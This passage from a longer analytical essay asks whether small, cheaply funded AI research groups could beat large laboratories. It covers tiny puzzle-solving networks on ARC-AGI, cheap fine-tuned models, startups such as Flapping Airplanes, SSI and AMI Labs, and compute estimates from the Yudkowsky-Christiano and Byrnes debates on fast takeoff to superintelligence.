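It did lead the language models in her comparison on hard Sudokus and large mazes, where they solved none. This lead has little practical value, since ordinary Sudoku programs have long solved such puzzles. The best scores on the two tests also came from different networks. The version with the best Sudoku score solved none of the mazes, while the version that solved 85.3% of the mazes solved 74.7% of the Sudokus.

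*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1 (2025)* examines a copy of TRM that ARC Prize had trained to check the result. With a blank or random identification number, its accuracy fell to zero, so TRM has the same limitation as HRM. Voting added almost 11 percentage points to the score. The software turns, mirrors and recolours each puzzle to make a thousand versions, solves them all and takes the most common answer. TRM reached most of its accuracy after the first step of recursion, which agrees with ARC Prize's finding that repetition matters more for training HRM than for using it.

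An even smaller network can achieve part of that score. CompressARC, which came third in the same paper competition, has 76,000 parameters and solves 20% of ARC-AGI-1. It trains from scratch on each puzzle, for about 20 minutes on a single gaming card, so it can't carry any skill from one puzzle to the next.

Large companies noticed TRM quickly. A team from Nvidia won ARC Prize's 2025 contest, scoring 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle. Its system included components based on TRM, which Jolicoeur-Martineau had published only weeks before.

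### Successors in 2026

The tiny networks kept improving in 2026. In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) report that a network of 13.6 million parameters scored 59.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 11.7% on ARC-AGI-2. They limited how much each step could change the network's notes, because small errors add up over many repetitions. They also confirmed that separate slow and fast modules bring no consistent benefit.

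Their comparison with earlier networks needs care. They say they retrained HRM and TRM, but the ARC-AGI-1 scores they give for both are identical to the published ones, so they may have taken these scores from the earlier papers. On ARC-AGI-2 their TRM scored 2.5%, a third of what Jolicoeur-Martineau had reported. With 120 puzzles, 2.5% is three correct answers and 11.7% is 14, so small differences in training or luck can change the ranking. All these scores are for public puzzles.

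Meanwhile the best general models improved much more. When Shakhvalieva and colleagues published in September, those models were scoring 97% to 98% on ARC-AGI-1. TRM had been about 22 points behind Grok 4 in 2025, and a year later its best successor was almost 40 points behind the leaders.

Other researchers have tried to make the method more general. TRM gives a single fixed answer, so it is no use for questions that have many. *Generative Recursive Reasoning (2026)* addresses this with a network that can produce varied answers. Training it for ARC-AGI takes five days on eight gaming cards. *Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models (2026)* adapts the recursion to models that write text, by refining the model's internal state several times before it chooses each token. Making this work would be important because writing text is what makes language models general, but so far it is a small-scale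 experiment.

In August the company Pathway announced BDH-CQ, a network with 150 million parameters. It reads a puzzle's examples when it answers and stores what they show in a memory that changes as it reads. It needs no retraining for a new puzzle, which removes the most artificial limitation of HRM and TRM. *BDH-CQ (2026)* reports 29.5% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at a computed cost of $0.0007 per puzzle. Pathway (2026) says that an outside evaluator reproduced the result without access to the network's internals, and that no earlier system had reached the same accuracy as cheaply.

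BDH-CQ therefore led on cost at a given accuracy, but the size of its lead depended on other companies' prices. Pathway wrote that the cheapest comparable OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored 34.2% and cost 57 times as much. After OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%, TechRadar's *11X cheaper than ChatGPT* put the difference at 11 times. Pathway acknowledges that BDH-CQ specialises in visual puzzles, while the competing models are general. The company plans to extend the design to language and mathematics, but a result on coloured grids doesn't show that it will work there.

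### Cheap further training

A small team can get closer to general ability by starting from a language model someone else has trained. VibeThinker-1.5B, which the Chinese social media company Weibo released in November 2025, started from an open-weight Alibaba model that had 1.5 billion parameters and extra training in mathematics. *Tiny Model, Big Logic (2025)* puts the cost of Weibo's further training at $7,800. DeepSeek's equivalent figure for R1 was $294,000.

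Weibo's researchers trained the model in two phases. They first trained it on worked solutions, aiming for a wide range of correct approaches instead of the single most reliable one. They then used reinforcement learning, much like R1's, on questions with checkable answers. They gave the most weight to questions the model got right about half the time, because it learns most from those.

VibeThinker-1.5B scored higher than R1 in three mathematics competitions: 80.3% against 79.8% on AIME 2024, 74.4% against 70.0% on AIME 2025, and 50.4% against 41.7% on HMMT 2025. The two 2025 results are better evidence because Alibaba released the base model before those competitions took place. The half-point difference on AIME 2024 amounts to less than one question.

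The $7,800 covers only GPU time for the further training. It excludes salaries and what Alibaba spent on the base model, which the method needs. If stronger models wrote the worked solutions, it excludes that cost too. R1's $294,000 also excludes its base model, which makes the comparison fairer. But DeepSeek had to develop its method first, and Weibo could then read about it.

VibeThinker-1.5B is much weaker on knowledge than on mathematics. It scored 46.7% on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, while R1 scored 71.5%. A model with 1.5 billion parameters has little room to store facts, and training it to reason doesn't add them. Epoch AI described the same weakness in distilled models.

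Weibo's VibeThinker-1.5B didn't have a capability lead either. It matched R1 at very low cost, but R1 was ten months old by then and had been behind OpenAI's o3 from the start.

Its successor, which is twice the size, comes closer to the frontier. *VibeThinker-3B (2026)*, published in June, compares it with the leading models of the day and claims first-tier results on many tasks with checkable answers. The model reaches the leading group only with an additional technique that the report calls CLR. The report says it does not claim that the model can replace general ones. The scores for both models come from Weibo's own reports. The first model's parameters are public, so outsiders can repeat its tests more easily than they could check a harness that depends on a company's changing product.

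### When a small team can be first

The ARC-AGI contest of 2024 may be the best evidence that a small team can make up for a very large difference in compute. Contestants had to run their programs on limited hardware without calling outside models, and the best score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 33% to 55.5%. On a separate leaderboard that allowed the laboratories' models and about a thousand times the compute budget, the best score was Berman's 53.6%. ARC Prize (2024) found it surprising that the scores on the two leaderboards stayed so close.

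The two groups used different hidden puzzles, so the scores aren't exactly comparable. But a factor of a thousand is much larger than the 140 that the example group would need to match Grok 4. The contestants could achieve it because extra compute raised scores very little on these puzzles with the language models of the time. Then, before the end of the year, OpenAI's o3-preview, a reasoning model, made the extra compute useful and scored over 75%.

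ARC Prize had already heard that several large laboratories were starting internal projects on the puzzles, and in 2025 OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all reported ARC-AGI scores for their models. Similarly, small teams won ImageNet until the largest companies began to compete. The large laboratories entered faster with ARC-AGI because they already had the hardware and only had to start working on the test.

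Laboratories' scores on a test become harder to interpret once they pay attention to it. When ARC Prize checked Gemini 3 Deep Think, it sent the grids as plain numbers and didn't mention ARC-AGI or colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses, so it had evidently learned a lot about these puzzles in training. ARC Prize thinks this helps models even on hidden puzzles, because those resemble the public ones, but can't say how much. Part of Deep Think's advantage when it passed Land may therefore have been familiarity with the test.

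ARC Prize argues that present reasoning systems can reliably learn a type of task if the underlying model knows enough about the subject and a program can check the answers. The puzzles, competition mathematics and much of programming meet both conditions. In other fields, a small team would first have to collect expert knowledge and build a way to check answers, which ARC Prize describes as expensive, specialised work. The example group could afford this for one subject. The computing can be far cheaper. Land's full run on the public puzzles cost $2,390.

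## Startups funded to find a different method

Since 2024 investors have put tens of billions of dollars into "neolabs", startups that do research before they have much to sell. Rojas (2026), in *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff*, cites one count of 29 neolabs that had raised $23 billion and another of more than 40 that had raised over $40 billion. Some of these companies want to replace large language models, or the way laboratories train them. Their results will help show whether a small, well-funded group can find what the large laboratories miss.

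Unlike AlexNet and GPT-3, the neolabs are on record before anyone knows which of them will succeed, so the failures will count too. With this many attempts, even poor odds add up. If each of the 29 had a 2% chance of a major breakthrough, and the chances were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.98^29 = 44%

The 2% is only an illustration, and the chances aren't independent, because several of the companies are pursuing similar ideas. Still, one success among dozens would be weak evidence that a typical small group has a good chance.

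### Flapping Airplanes

The brothers Ben and Asher Spector and Aidan Smith founded Flapping Airplanes in San Francisco in late 2025.

Cahn writes in *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes* that Smith had worked at Neuralink, which makes brain implants, and that Asher Spector came from a doctoral program in statistics at Stanford. Cahn wrote the article for Sequoia, a venture firm that has invested in Flapping Airplanes.

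In January 2026 Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion, according to Harvard Statistics' *Asher Spector Featured in the Wall Street Journal* (2026). TBPN Digest's *Flapping Airplanes raises $180M at $1.5B valuation* (2026) reports that the company was two months old and had 11 people. In October it raised another $1 billion at a valuation of $6 billion, according to Stanciuc's *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. At that point it had no product, no revenue and "a couple dozen people", a phrase Rojas quotes from the investor Index Ventures.

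Its main aim is to train models on far less data. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports that this might take new loss functions, which measure a model's errors, or a replacement for gradient descent, the procedure that corrects them. In gradient descent, each training step computes

new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient

The gradient gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, so subtracting it reduces the error. Each step is small, which may be one reason models need so many examples.

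The company is also writing its own version of the software that runs Nvidia's GPUs, to get more work out of each chip. Faster software lets a chip process the same data sooner, but it doesn't reduce the amount of data the model needs. Rojas nevertheless presents the software as the means of training on less data.

Reports of the October round describe plans and software, but no measured gain in data efficiency. The closest published evidence is about chips, and comes from the Stanford group where Ben Spector worked. He co-wrote *ParallelKittens* (Sul, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which describes software that links several GPUs. A GPU normally runs a model as a series of small programs, called kernels, and part of the chip sits idle between them. The group's earlier *Look Ma, No Bubbles! Designing a Low-Latency Megakernel for Llama-1B* (Hazy Research, 2025) describes merging the kernels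 into a single "megakernel", which ran a small language model over 1.5 times as fast as existing systems.

Gains of this kind are valuable but limited. Asher Spector told Bloomberg that even 10% more performance from each chip would be worth a great deal, and on OpenAI's $50 billion of compute that would be about $5 billion a year. But the example group's GPUs already run at about 40% of their theoretical peak, so perfect software could make them at most 2.5 times as productive, and the group needs a factor of 140 to match Grok 4. To overtake anyone, Flapping Airplanes will therefore need a better learning method.

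### How much less data people need

People seem to learn language from a tiny fraction of what a model reads. Suppose a person hears or reads 30,000 words a day, which is generous for a child. By the age of 18 that comes to

30,000 words × 365 days × 18 years = about 200 million words

or roughly 260 million tokens. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion, about 56,000 times as many. Flapping Airplanes estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models. With V3 as the comparison, the lower figure implies about 17,000 words a day, which is plausible. The higher one implies only 1,700, so it needs either a very quiet childhood or a model trained on far more text than V3.

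The comparison also leaves out what each learner ends up knowing. V3 can answer questions in more languages and subjects than any 18-year-old. A fair comparison would measure how much data each needs to reach the same level of skill, and for many skills the ratio would be smaller.

A common objection is that the word count omits the other senses. If the eyes send the brain one megabyte a second for 16 waking hours a day, they send about 3.8 × 10^14 bytes over 18 years. V3's training text, at four bytes a token, is about 5.9 × 10^13 bytes, so by this measure the person has received about six times as much data as the model. But most of what the eyes send is repetition, since a room looks much the same from one second to the next. People blind from birth also learn to speak and reason, so sight can't be the whole explanation.

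Evolution may supply the rest. On this view, a baby's brain is the result of a search over hundreds of millions of years, which should count as training. But the human genome has only about 3 billion letters, each one of four, which is about 750 megabytes of information. V3's parameters take up nearly 900 times as much space even at one byte each. So the genome can't encode anything like a finished model's parameters, but it could encode a very good way of learning. This is encouraging for Flapping Airplanes because it suggests that such a method exists and has a short description, though it gives no reason to think that two dozen people can find it quickly.

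A method that needed much less data might not need less compute. A model that learned from a thousandth of the text would use as much compute as a model of the same size that read all of it once, if it went over its smaller share a thousand times. According to TBPN Digest, Smith suspects that data-efficient models may be no cheaper to run and could even be larger, and he cites the human brain as a precedent. Data efficiency therefore isn't the same as the private multiplier that the example group needs.

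A method that learns from less data would help most where data is scarce and buying more chips doesn't produce more of it. Flapping Airplanes has mentioned robotics and science as possible uses. The advantage is likely to be smaller in mathematics and programming, where a laboratory can use compute to generate data by having a model attempt problems and checking its answers, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero.

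Jerry Tworek, a former senior researcher at OpenAI, founded Core Automation to build models that need 100 times less data and keep learning from experience. The Decoder reports that he was seeking to raise $500 million to $1 billion.

### Safe Superintelligence and AMI Labs

Ilya Sutskever, who worked on AlexNet and was later OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in 2024 with Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross. The company plans to release no product until it has built superintelligence, AI much better than people in essentially all fields. In 2025, when SSI had about 20 employees, Sutskever was telling associates that he had found a "different mountain to climb", according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

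He has said little about SSI's approach. He thinks current models generalise badly, doing very well on some tasks but failing when the setting changes, and he told the press that SSI studies "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions". Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA* notes that SSI has disclosed neither its architecture nor its training method.

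In July 2026 Nvidia invested in SSI and agreed to supply hardware that would raise SSI's compute tenfold. Until then SSI had relied mainly on Google's chips, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. The companies didn't disclose the sum, which press reports put at $5 billion. Without a starting figure, it's unclear how much compute SSI would have after the increase.

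Nvidia's investment is weak evidence that any one of these methods works, because Nvidia also gained a customer from Google and has invested in Flapping Airplanes and AMI Labs as well. Xataka, however, argues that Nvidia wouldn't have invested so much without reasonable confidence in the research, and *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026) reports that Nvidia got a rare look at it.

In late August an investor said SSI's first model was days away, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). Two months later Rojas wrote that the company had still released no research or product.

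AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence) is more open about its method. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, founded it after leaving Meta in November 2025. The company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. LeCun accepts that language models are useful, especially for writing code, but says they won't lead to human-level intelligence. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he was still calling them a dead end in July.

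AMI is building world models, which learn how the physical world behaves and predict what an action will do. Its approach builds on the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which LeCun introduced in 2022. One part of the system, the encoder, turns a scene into a short list of numbers. Another, the predictor, uses the visible part of the scene to guess the numbers for a hidden or later part. Training reduces

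error = |predictor(encoder(visible part)) − encoder(hidden part)|²

A model that predicts every pixel of a video has to predict how each leaf on a tree will move. A JEPA can ignore this detail if its encoder discards it. But the encoder could also discard everything. If it produces the same numbers for every scene, the error is zero and the system has learned nothing, so designers have to add something to the training to prevent this.

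LeCun gave no date for a first world model when AMI raised its money, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said the company starts with fundamental research and people shouldn't expect a product in three months.

### Which of them are still small

All three companies have far more money than the example group, which spends $50 million a year. Their spending rates aren't public, so the table assumes each company's funding lasts five years. It also assumes they divide their money as the example group does, with half going to compute and a fifth of each year's compute going to the largest run. The last column is the multiplier each would need to match Grok 4 under these assumptions, compared with 140 for the example group.

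| Company | Money raised | Years of the example group's spending | Assumed spending per year | Multiplier needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flapping Airplanes | $1.18 billion | 24 | $236 million | about 30 |
| AMI Labs | $1.03 billion | 21 | $206 million | about 34 |
| SSI | $7 billion to $8 billion | 140 to 160 | $1.4 billion to $1.6 billion | 4 to 5 |

SSI's total is uncertain because Globes gives $7 billion, while the rounds that Xataka lists add up to $8 billion.

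None of the three is small by the first section's standard of tens of millions of dollars a year. Flapping Airplanes was close to that standard before October, since its first $180 million would have funded the example group for more than three and a half years. It still has fewer people than the example group. SSI is small only in staff, with just over 50 employees in August, about a hundredth of Anthropic's number. On these assumptions, SSI could match Grok 4 with an advantage no greater than DeepSeek seems to have had over OpenAI. But the best models have improved since Grok 4, and SSI's assumed compute budget is less than a sixtieth of what OpenAI planned to spend in 2026.

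Subquadratic is a better example of a small company. In May 2026 it raised €26.8 million, less than the example group spends in a year, and launched a language model called SubQ. In an ordinary transformer, doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work of looking back at earlier tokens. SubQ uses a different form of attention to reduce that work. Clubic's *Une startup affirme avoir une IA plus rapide et moins chère* (2026) reports that outside tests by the data company Appen confirmed some of the gains on texts of up to 2 million tokens. No one had measured its performance at the 12 million tokens that Subquadratic claimed at launch. Processing long texts more cheaply would be useful, but this is an improvement to language models, and it doesn't show that SubQ can do anything a frontier laboratory's model can't.

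### Why a small group might look elsewhere

A large laboratory could afford research of this kind. A hundred projects with the example group's compute budget would cost $2.5 billion a year, or 5% of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026. If large laboratories neglect unusual ideas, it is more likely because their managers and researchers gain too little from pursuing them than because of the cost.

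At a company with a popular product, most researchers can do something useful for its next version, so an idea that might produce results in ten years has to compete with that work for people and chips. Tworek says he left OpenAI because the fundamental research he wanted to do was no longer a priority there. His account is first-hand, but he was raising money for a rival. Flapping Airplanes has put off finding customers because its founders think commercial pressure would draw effort away from the research.

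The startups' investors make a similar case. Cahn contrasts laboratories that prioritise computing and results within a year or two with those that make many long-shot bets over five to ten years. GV's *Better Wings* criticises the industry as "hyper-focused on scale", and Index Ventures' *Taking Flight* repeats the founders' belief that models could learn as much from orders of magnitude less data. These articles explain why the investors bought shares but contain no test of the idea.

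A startup also has less to lose by abandoning language models. AMI has no products built on them, whereas OpenAI would have to replace the basis of its products if LeCun is right, and much of what its engineers know would lose value.

History only partly supports this argument. The Toronto team won with an unfashionable method, but OpenAI overtook Google by concentrating its compute on a published one. Flapping Airplanes is making the opposite bet, that the large laboratories now concentrate too much on known methods and don't search enough for new ones.

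### What stands in the way

A new method has to work at scale, and small experiments can't always show whether it will. The tiny puzzle-solving networks, for example, did worse on Sudoku with more layers. SSI now seems to need larger experiments. Sutskever said in July that it had research worth scaling up and that a large Nvidia computer would make this possible. OpenAI likewise turned to Microsoft before it trained GPT-3. Some researchers expect a new paradigm to need almost no compute, but SSI isn't planning on that basis.

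Large companies also pay for unusual research, sometimes for years. LeCun introduced JEPA while he was Meta's chief AI scientist, so AMI's method began inside a large laboratory. Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns a stake in Flapping Airplanes through its venture arm, GV. If the startup succeeds, Alphabet will share in the profits even if Google's own researchers missed the idea.

The startups can also lose their people. Gross, one of SSI's three founders, left for Meta in 2025. Flapping Airplanes tries to avoid bidding for famous researchers by hiring people who might otherwise have started a doctorate or joined a trading firm. That makes hiring cheaper at first, but anyone who helps find a much better method will soon be worth a great deal to OpenAI or Google, and will take some of the knowledge with them if they leave.

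Two of the companies don't plan to keep their methods to themselves. AMI intends to release code openly, and Flapping Airplanes eventually wants to sell its technology to make AI cheaper for other companies. The large laboratories would be obvious customers, and they would gain the most from it because of their hardware. Only SSI works in near-total secrecy. In 2025 it discouraged employees from naming it on LinkedIn, and job candidates had to lock their phones in a signal-blocking box before entering its offices. SSI is therefore the most likely of the three to keep a multiplier private, but its funding is also the least like the example group's.

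## The argument that a small group could reach superintelligence first

Ilya Sutskever thinks SSI's research now needs a much larger computer. A more radical view is that the right method would need very little hardware, so a handful of people could take it from an obscure prototype to superintelligence before a large laboratory could respond. If so, the 140-fold gap between the example group and Grok 4 would hardly matter. No one has built such a system, so the argument rests on inferences from the human brain and the history of other technologies.

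### The debates of 2008 and 2021

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, debated on a blog whether one AI project could pull far ahead of the rest. Hanson expected AI to change the world gradually, as farming and industry had. He thought many people would contribute inventions over several decades, each making others possible, so no single project would gain a large lead. Yudkowsky expected that once researchers had built a human-like AI, extra hardware and the AI's own abilities would carry it to superintelligence within a few hours to a few years. The first project to reach superintelligence could leave everyone else behind. This summary follows *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* on Astral Codex Ten, whose author, Scott Alexander, read the debate as it happened.

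Hanson also thought that the first AIs would be computer copies of human brains, which looks less likely now that machine learning has advanced so much faster. In a 2018 essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that takeoff, the passage from AI of roughly human ability to superintelligence, would be gradual. He calls takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. The economy now takes about 25 years to double, so in a slow takeoff growth would rise from about 3% a year to 19% before it reached 100%. Alexander reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

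In a debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which would itself transform the economy (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). So the world would see the more intelligent AI coming, and companies would invest heavily in it.

Christiano's case against small groups rests on how crowded a field is. In another part of his discussion with Yudkowsky, he says that small ideas rarely have a big impact without a lot of further work. The more people have searched an area, the more confident he is that doing much better will take many separate advances. He thinks this pattern is very strong in big industries such as machine learning and semiconductors. In Yudkowsky's paraphrase, Christiano allows for a big secret only where the industry was tiny and the invention was nearly worthless by itself. AlexNet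 is consistent with this, since Google hadn't entered the ImageNet contest. The field of language models in 2026 is extremely crowded.

Yudkowsky accepts that every breakthrough has precursors, but he denies that their effects are proportionate to how many of the ideas they contain. An earlier machine may have 19 of the 20 ideas that the final one needs and still do far less than 95% of its work. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but none that flew just slightly slower. No cryptocurrency from the year before Bitcoin used 95% of its ideas and handled 10% as many transactions. An unimpressive precursor also won't persuade a company's board to spend $100 million on scaling it up. This last point matters most for a small group, because it means a valuable method could stay cheap and neglected until it was nearly finished.

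Yudkowsky's main example is human evolution. According to Astral Codex Ten, the step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and the step from chimpanzees to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second led to mathematics and spaceships. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so he infers that a small change in design can greatly increase general ability. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so large improvements could go unused, whereas companies select for usefulness and would adopt such improvements as they became available.

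Alexander compares evolution to a company that makes excellent products but forgot to set up a sales department. When it finally opens one, its sales leap, but a company that cared about profit would never have left such an easy gain for so long. He concluded that the chimpanzee example deserves little weight. The example does show that minds can improve abruptly by the measures people care about, but such a jump could equally well happen inside OpenAI or Google. For a small group to make it, the new method would also have to be cheap.

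### Byrnes's version

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that a small group could reach superintelligence first. Steven Byrnes studies the brain to work out how to make future AI safe. Byrnes thinks people will eventually replace language models with a new paradigm, or basic way of building AI, that learns more like the brain does. He expects it to need very little compute, and very little further research once it starts to look promising, so a small group could develop it into superintelligence within two years.

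Byrnes knows that most AI safety researchers find this implausible, and notes that Christiano has cited Yudkowsky's view that advanced AI "would likely emerge from a small group rather than a large industry" as evidence against Yudkowsky's judgement. Christiano mentioned it alongside Yudkowsky's incorrect prediction that physicists would turn out to be mistaken about the Higgs boson. Byrnes at first reported that Christiano had called the small-group view a failed prediction too, but reworded this after a commenter objected. Christiano has said that the idea looks "even more improbable and crazy than it did then", which is a judgement about the future. Events can't yet have refuted the small-group view, because no one has built a superintelligence.

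### What the brain shows

Byrnes starts with the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. He thinks that the whole cortex runs more or less one learning algorithm, which starts from random settings, and that this algorithm is the main source of human intelligence. Readers who doubt this can apply the argument to the whole brain, since its design has to fit in the genome. With that same design, unmodified, humans invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that no one has yet found.

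One objection is that if a much better method existed, someone would have found it by now. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with great profit potential, but he lists a few ideas that people could have had years earlier, including Bitcoin, wheels on suitcases and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that is still unsolved despite a $1 million prize but might have an elegant proof. These examples show that people can overlook a simple idea, though suitcase design never attracted billions of dollars a year, as AI research does. Byrnes also says that researchers haven't worked out how the cortex learns, despite decades of work and billions of dollars. That supports his claim that the method could still be undiscovered, but it is also a reason to doubt that 40 people would discover it.

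A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* draws the opposite lesson from recent work on language models. Alternatives to the transformer such as RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba process text in quite different ways but perform only about as well as it does. The commenter infers that all these designs run into the same limit and that most of the gains come from scale. Another commenter replies that the limit might come from the approach they all share. Both readings fit the evidence, so the evidence mainly gives reason to doubt that varying a language model's architecture will uncover the missing method.

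The same critic quotes the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning has already "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". If he is right, AI developers have less left to learn from the cortex than Byrnes believes. A third commenter, who has modelled the basal ganglia, a deeper part of the brain, also thinks the cortex does roughly the same kind of thing as a transformer. On this view, language models lack something like the brain's other regions. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the whole range of intellectual work people do, will then probably be a language model with additions. That would favour the large laboratories, which have the best language models to add to. Byrnes answers that the cortex is the part that matters, and that developers already know about the brain's other tricks and use them where they help.

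### Whether language models get there first

Byrnes believes that language models will never reach superintelligence, but says he isn't going to argue for this. His standard for AGI is the ability to carry out projects that people can manage without help from any other kind of intelligent being, such as writing a business plan, founding a company and building it up to $1 billion a year in revenue. He expects that language models will never manage such projects alone.

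He expects a ceiling because he thinks language models get almost all their power from imitating human text. Imitation leads quickly to impressive results, he argues, but gives no clear way to go much beyond existing human knowledge. Children, by contrast, can create a language that no one taught them, as deaf children in Nicaragua did when they developed Nicaraguan Sign Language.

Results from 2026 are evidence against this premise, but they don't refute it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of the four measures it examined, and that reasoning models were driving the acceleration. These models learn from their own attempts as well as from human text. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took first place on Epoch AI's capabilities index in September with a score of 166, although it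 didn't lead on software engineering. If imitation sets a ceiling, the best models hadn't visibly reached it by then. But neither result measures whether a model can run a company by itself, which is Byrnes's own test.

Others give language models much better odds. One commenter estimated about a 65% chance that they would be the main route to AGI, assuming AGI arrives before 2035, and perhaps a 30% chance that developers would reach superintelligence basically by scaling them. On the second estimate, superintelligence could well require a new paradigm, but in many of those cases AI systems would already be doing most of the research when it arrived.

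Language models might therefore discover the new method themselves. Byrnes expects them to help only in the way that earlier research tools did, such as search engines and programming software. He isn't sure it would matter if they did discover the method, because he is mainly concerned with the dangers after the paradigm changes. But it would matter a lot for who gets there first, since a large laboratory can run far more AI researchers than the example group can.

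### The compute claim in FLOP and dollars

Byrnes guesses that an AI could match a person, at human speed, on something like one gaming graphics card, and that this would be enough even to train it from scratch. He also expects training to take 1,000 times less compute than developers were using for language models in 2022. His yardstick is GPT-4, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP:

2 × 10^25 FLOP ÷ 1,000 = 2 × 10^22 FLOP

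At the speed and price assumed for the example group, this comes to

2 × 10^22 FLOP ÷ (4 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 3,600 seconds) = about 14,000 GPU-hours

14,000 GPU-hours × $2 = $28,000

People often compare such figures with the amount of calculation a human brain does in a lifetime. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* puts that amount at very roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP, 15 times Byrnes's figure. The commenter estimated that this much compute cost about $200,000 and would cost about $30,000 five years later. At the example group's prices, it would cost about $400,000.

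| Training run | FLOP | Cost at the example group's prices |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's new paradigm, to human level | 2 × 10^22 | $28,000 |
| One human lifetime | 3 × 10^23 | $420,000 |
| The example group's largest run | 3.6 × 10^24 | $5 million |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | $28 million |

In a year, the example group could pay for 900 runs of the size Byrnes estimates, or 60 runs that each use a human lifetime's worth of computation.

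Both figures are estimates. Spread over 30 years, 3 × 10^23 FLOP is about 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second, a little less than one of the example group's GPUs. Byrnes's total implies about a fifteenth of that. Which is closer depends on how much of the brain's activity counts as useful calculation, and Byrnes says his guess rests on many opinions about what the brain is computing. Another commenter asked why the comparison should start at birth and leave out evolution, which had access to far more data than any one person. The reply was that evolution is an extremely wasteful way to search. That is a good reason to give evolution less weight, but it doesn't establish how much of evolution's work a human designer would have to repeat.

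The figures are also only roughly consistent. Byrnes expects researchers to use "ten H100s or whatever" and training to take a couple of weeks. At the assumed speed, ten H100s would need 58 days for 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Finishing in two weeks would take about 40 H100s, though the difference doesn't matter for a group with 1,400 GPUs.

A more serious objection is that FLOP may be the wrong unit. The brain has an enormous number of connections, and a computer that imitated it might spend most of its time moving data instead of calculating. One commenter passed on an estimate that matching the brain in this respect would take 5,000 GPUs, more than three times what the example group has. This is weak evidence, because the estimate came from OpenAI's o3 model and the commenter hadn't checked it. But moving data is a real problem, and DeepSeek faced it when its GPUs were at risk of spending half their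 time exchanging data.

No result from 2026 tests the compute premise directly. BDH-CQ and the other tiny networks learned coloured-grid puzzles with very little compute, but none has come near the general ability Byrnes describes.

### How much more it takes to pass human level

The $28,000 would buy an AI at about the level of a person. Byrnes thinks going further would take only trivial extra research and more training time. He compares this to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned board games by playing against itself. He says it took a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled human, and very little more to make it far better than any human. Once someone has copied the brain's algorithm, he says, they could also improve on the brain by adding neurons, running the algorithm faster, giving it more curiosity, or making many copies that share what they learn.

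In a comment on the essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt examines the AlphaZero analogy and estimates that going from a skilled Go player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much compute. If other intellectual work resembles Go, we can multiply both starting points by this factor.

| Starting point | Compute to become strongly superhuman | Cost at the example group's prices |
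|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, 2 × 10^22 FLOP | 6 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^24 FLOP | $0.8 million to $8 million |
| Human lifetime, 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 9 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^25 FLOP | $12.5 million to $125 million |

With Byrnes's figure, the group's largest run falls inside the range. With the lifetime figure, even the low end would take half the group's yearly compute budget, and the high end would take five times that budget. Whether the example group would have enough compute for superintelligence therefore depends on a disagreement about the brain that seemed not to matter at human level.

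Greenblatt expects the real climb to be harder. In Go, a tenfold increase in compute may have been worth 2 to 4 standard deviations of human skill (a standard deviation measures how widely people's abilities vary). For AI systems that match top humans, he expects about 1.2. He counts the climb from skilled to strongly superhuman as about 5.5 standard deviations, so if that lower rate held throughout, the factor would be

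10^(5.5 ÷ 1.2) = about 38,000

Even from Byrnes's starting point, this comes to nearly 8 × 10^26 FLOP, more than Grok 4 used. A new paradigm might well produce more skill from the same compute, but reaching human level with little compute doesn't guarantee that going further will also take little.

### The last 30 person-years

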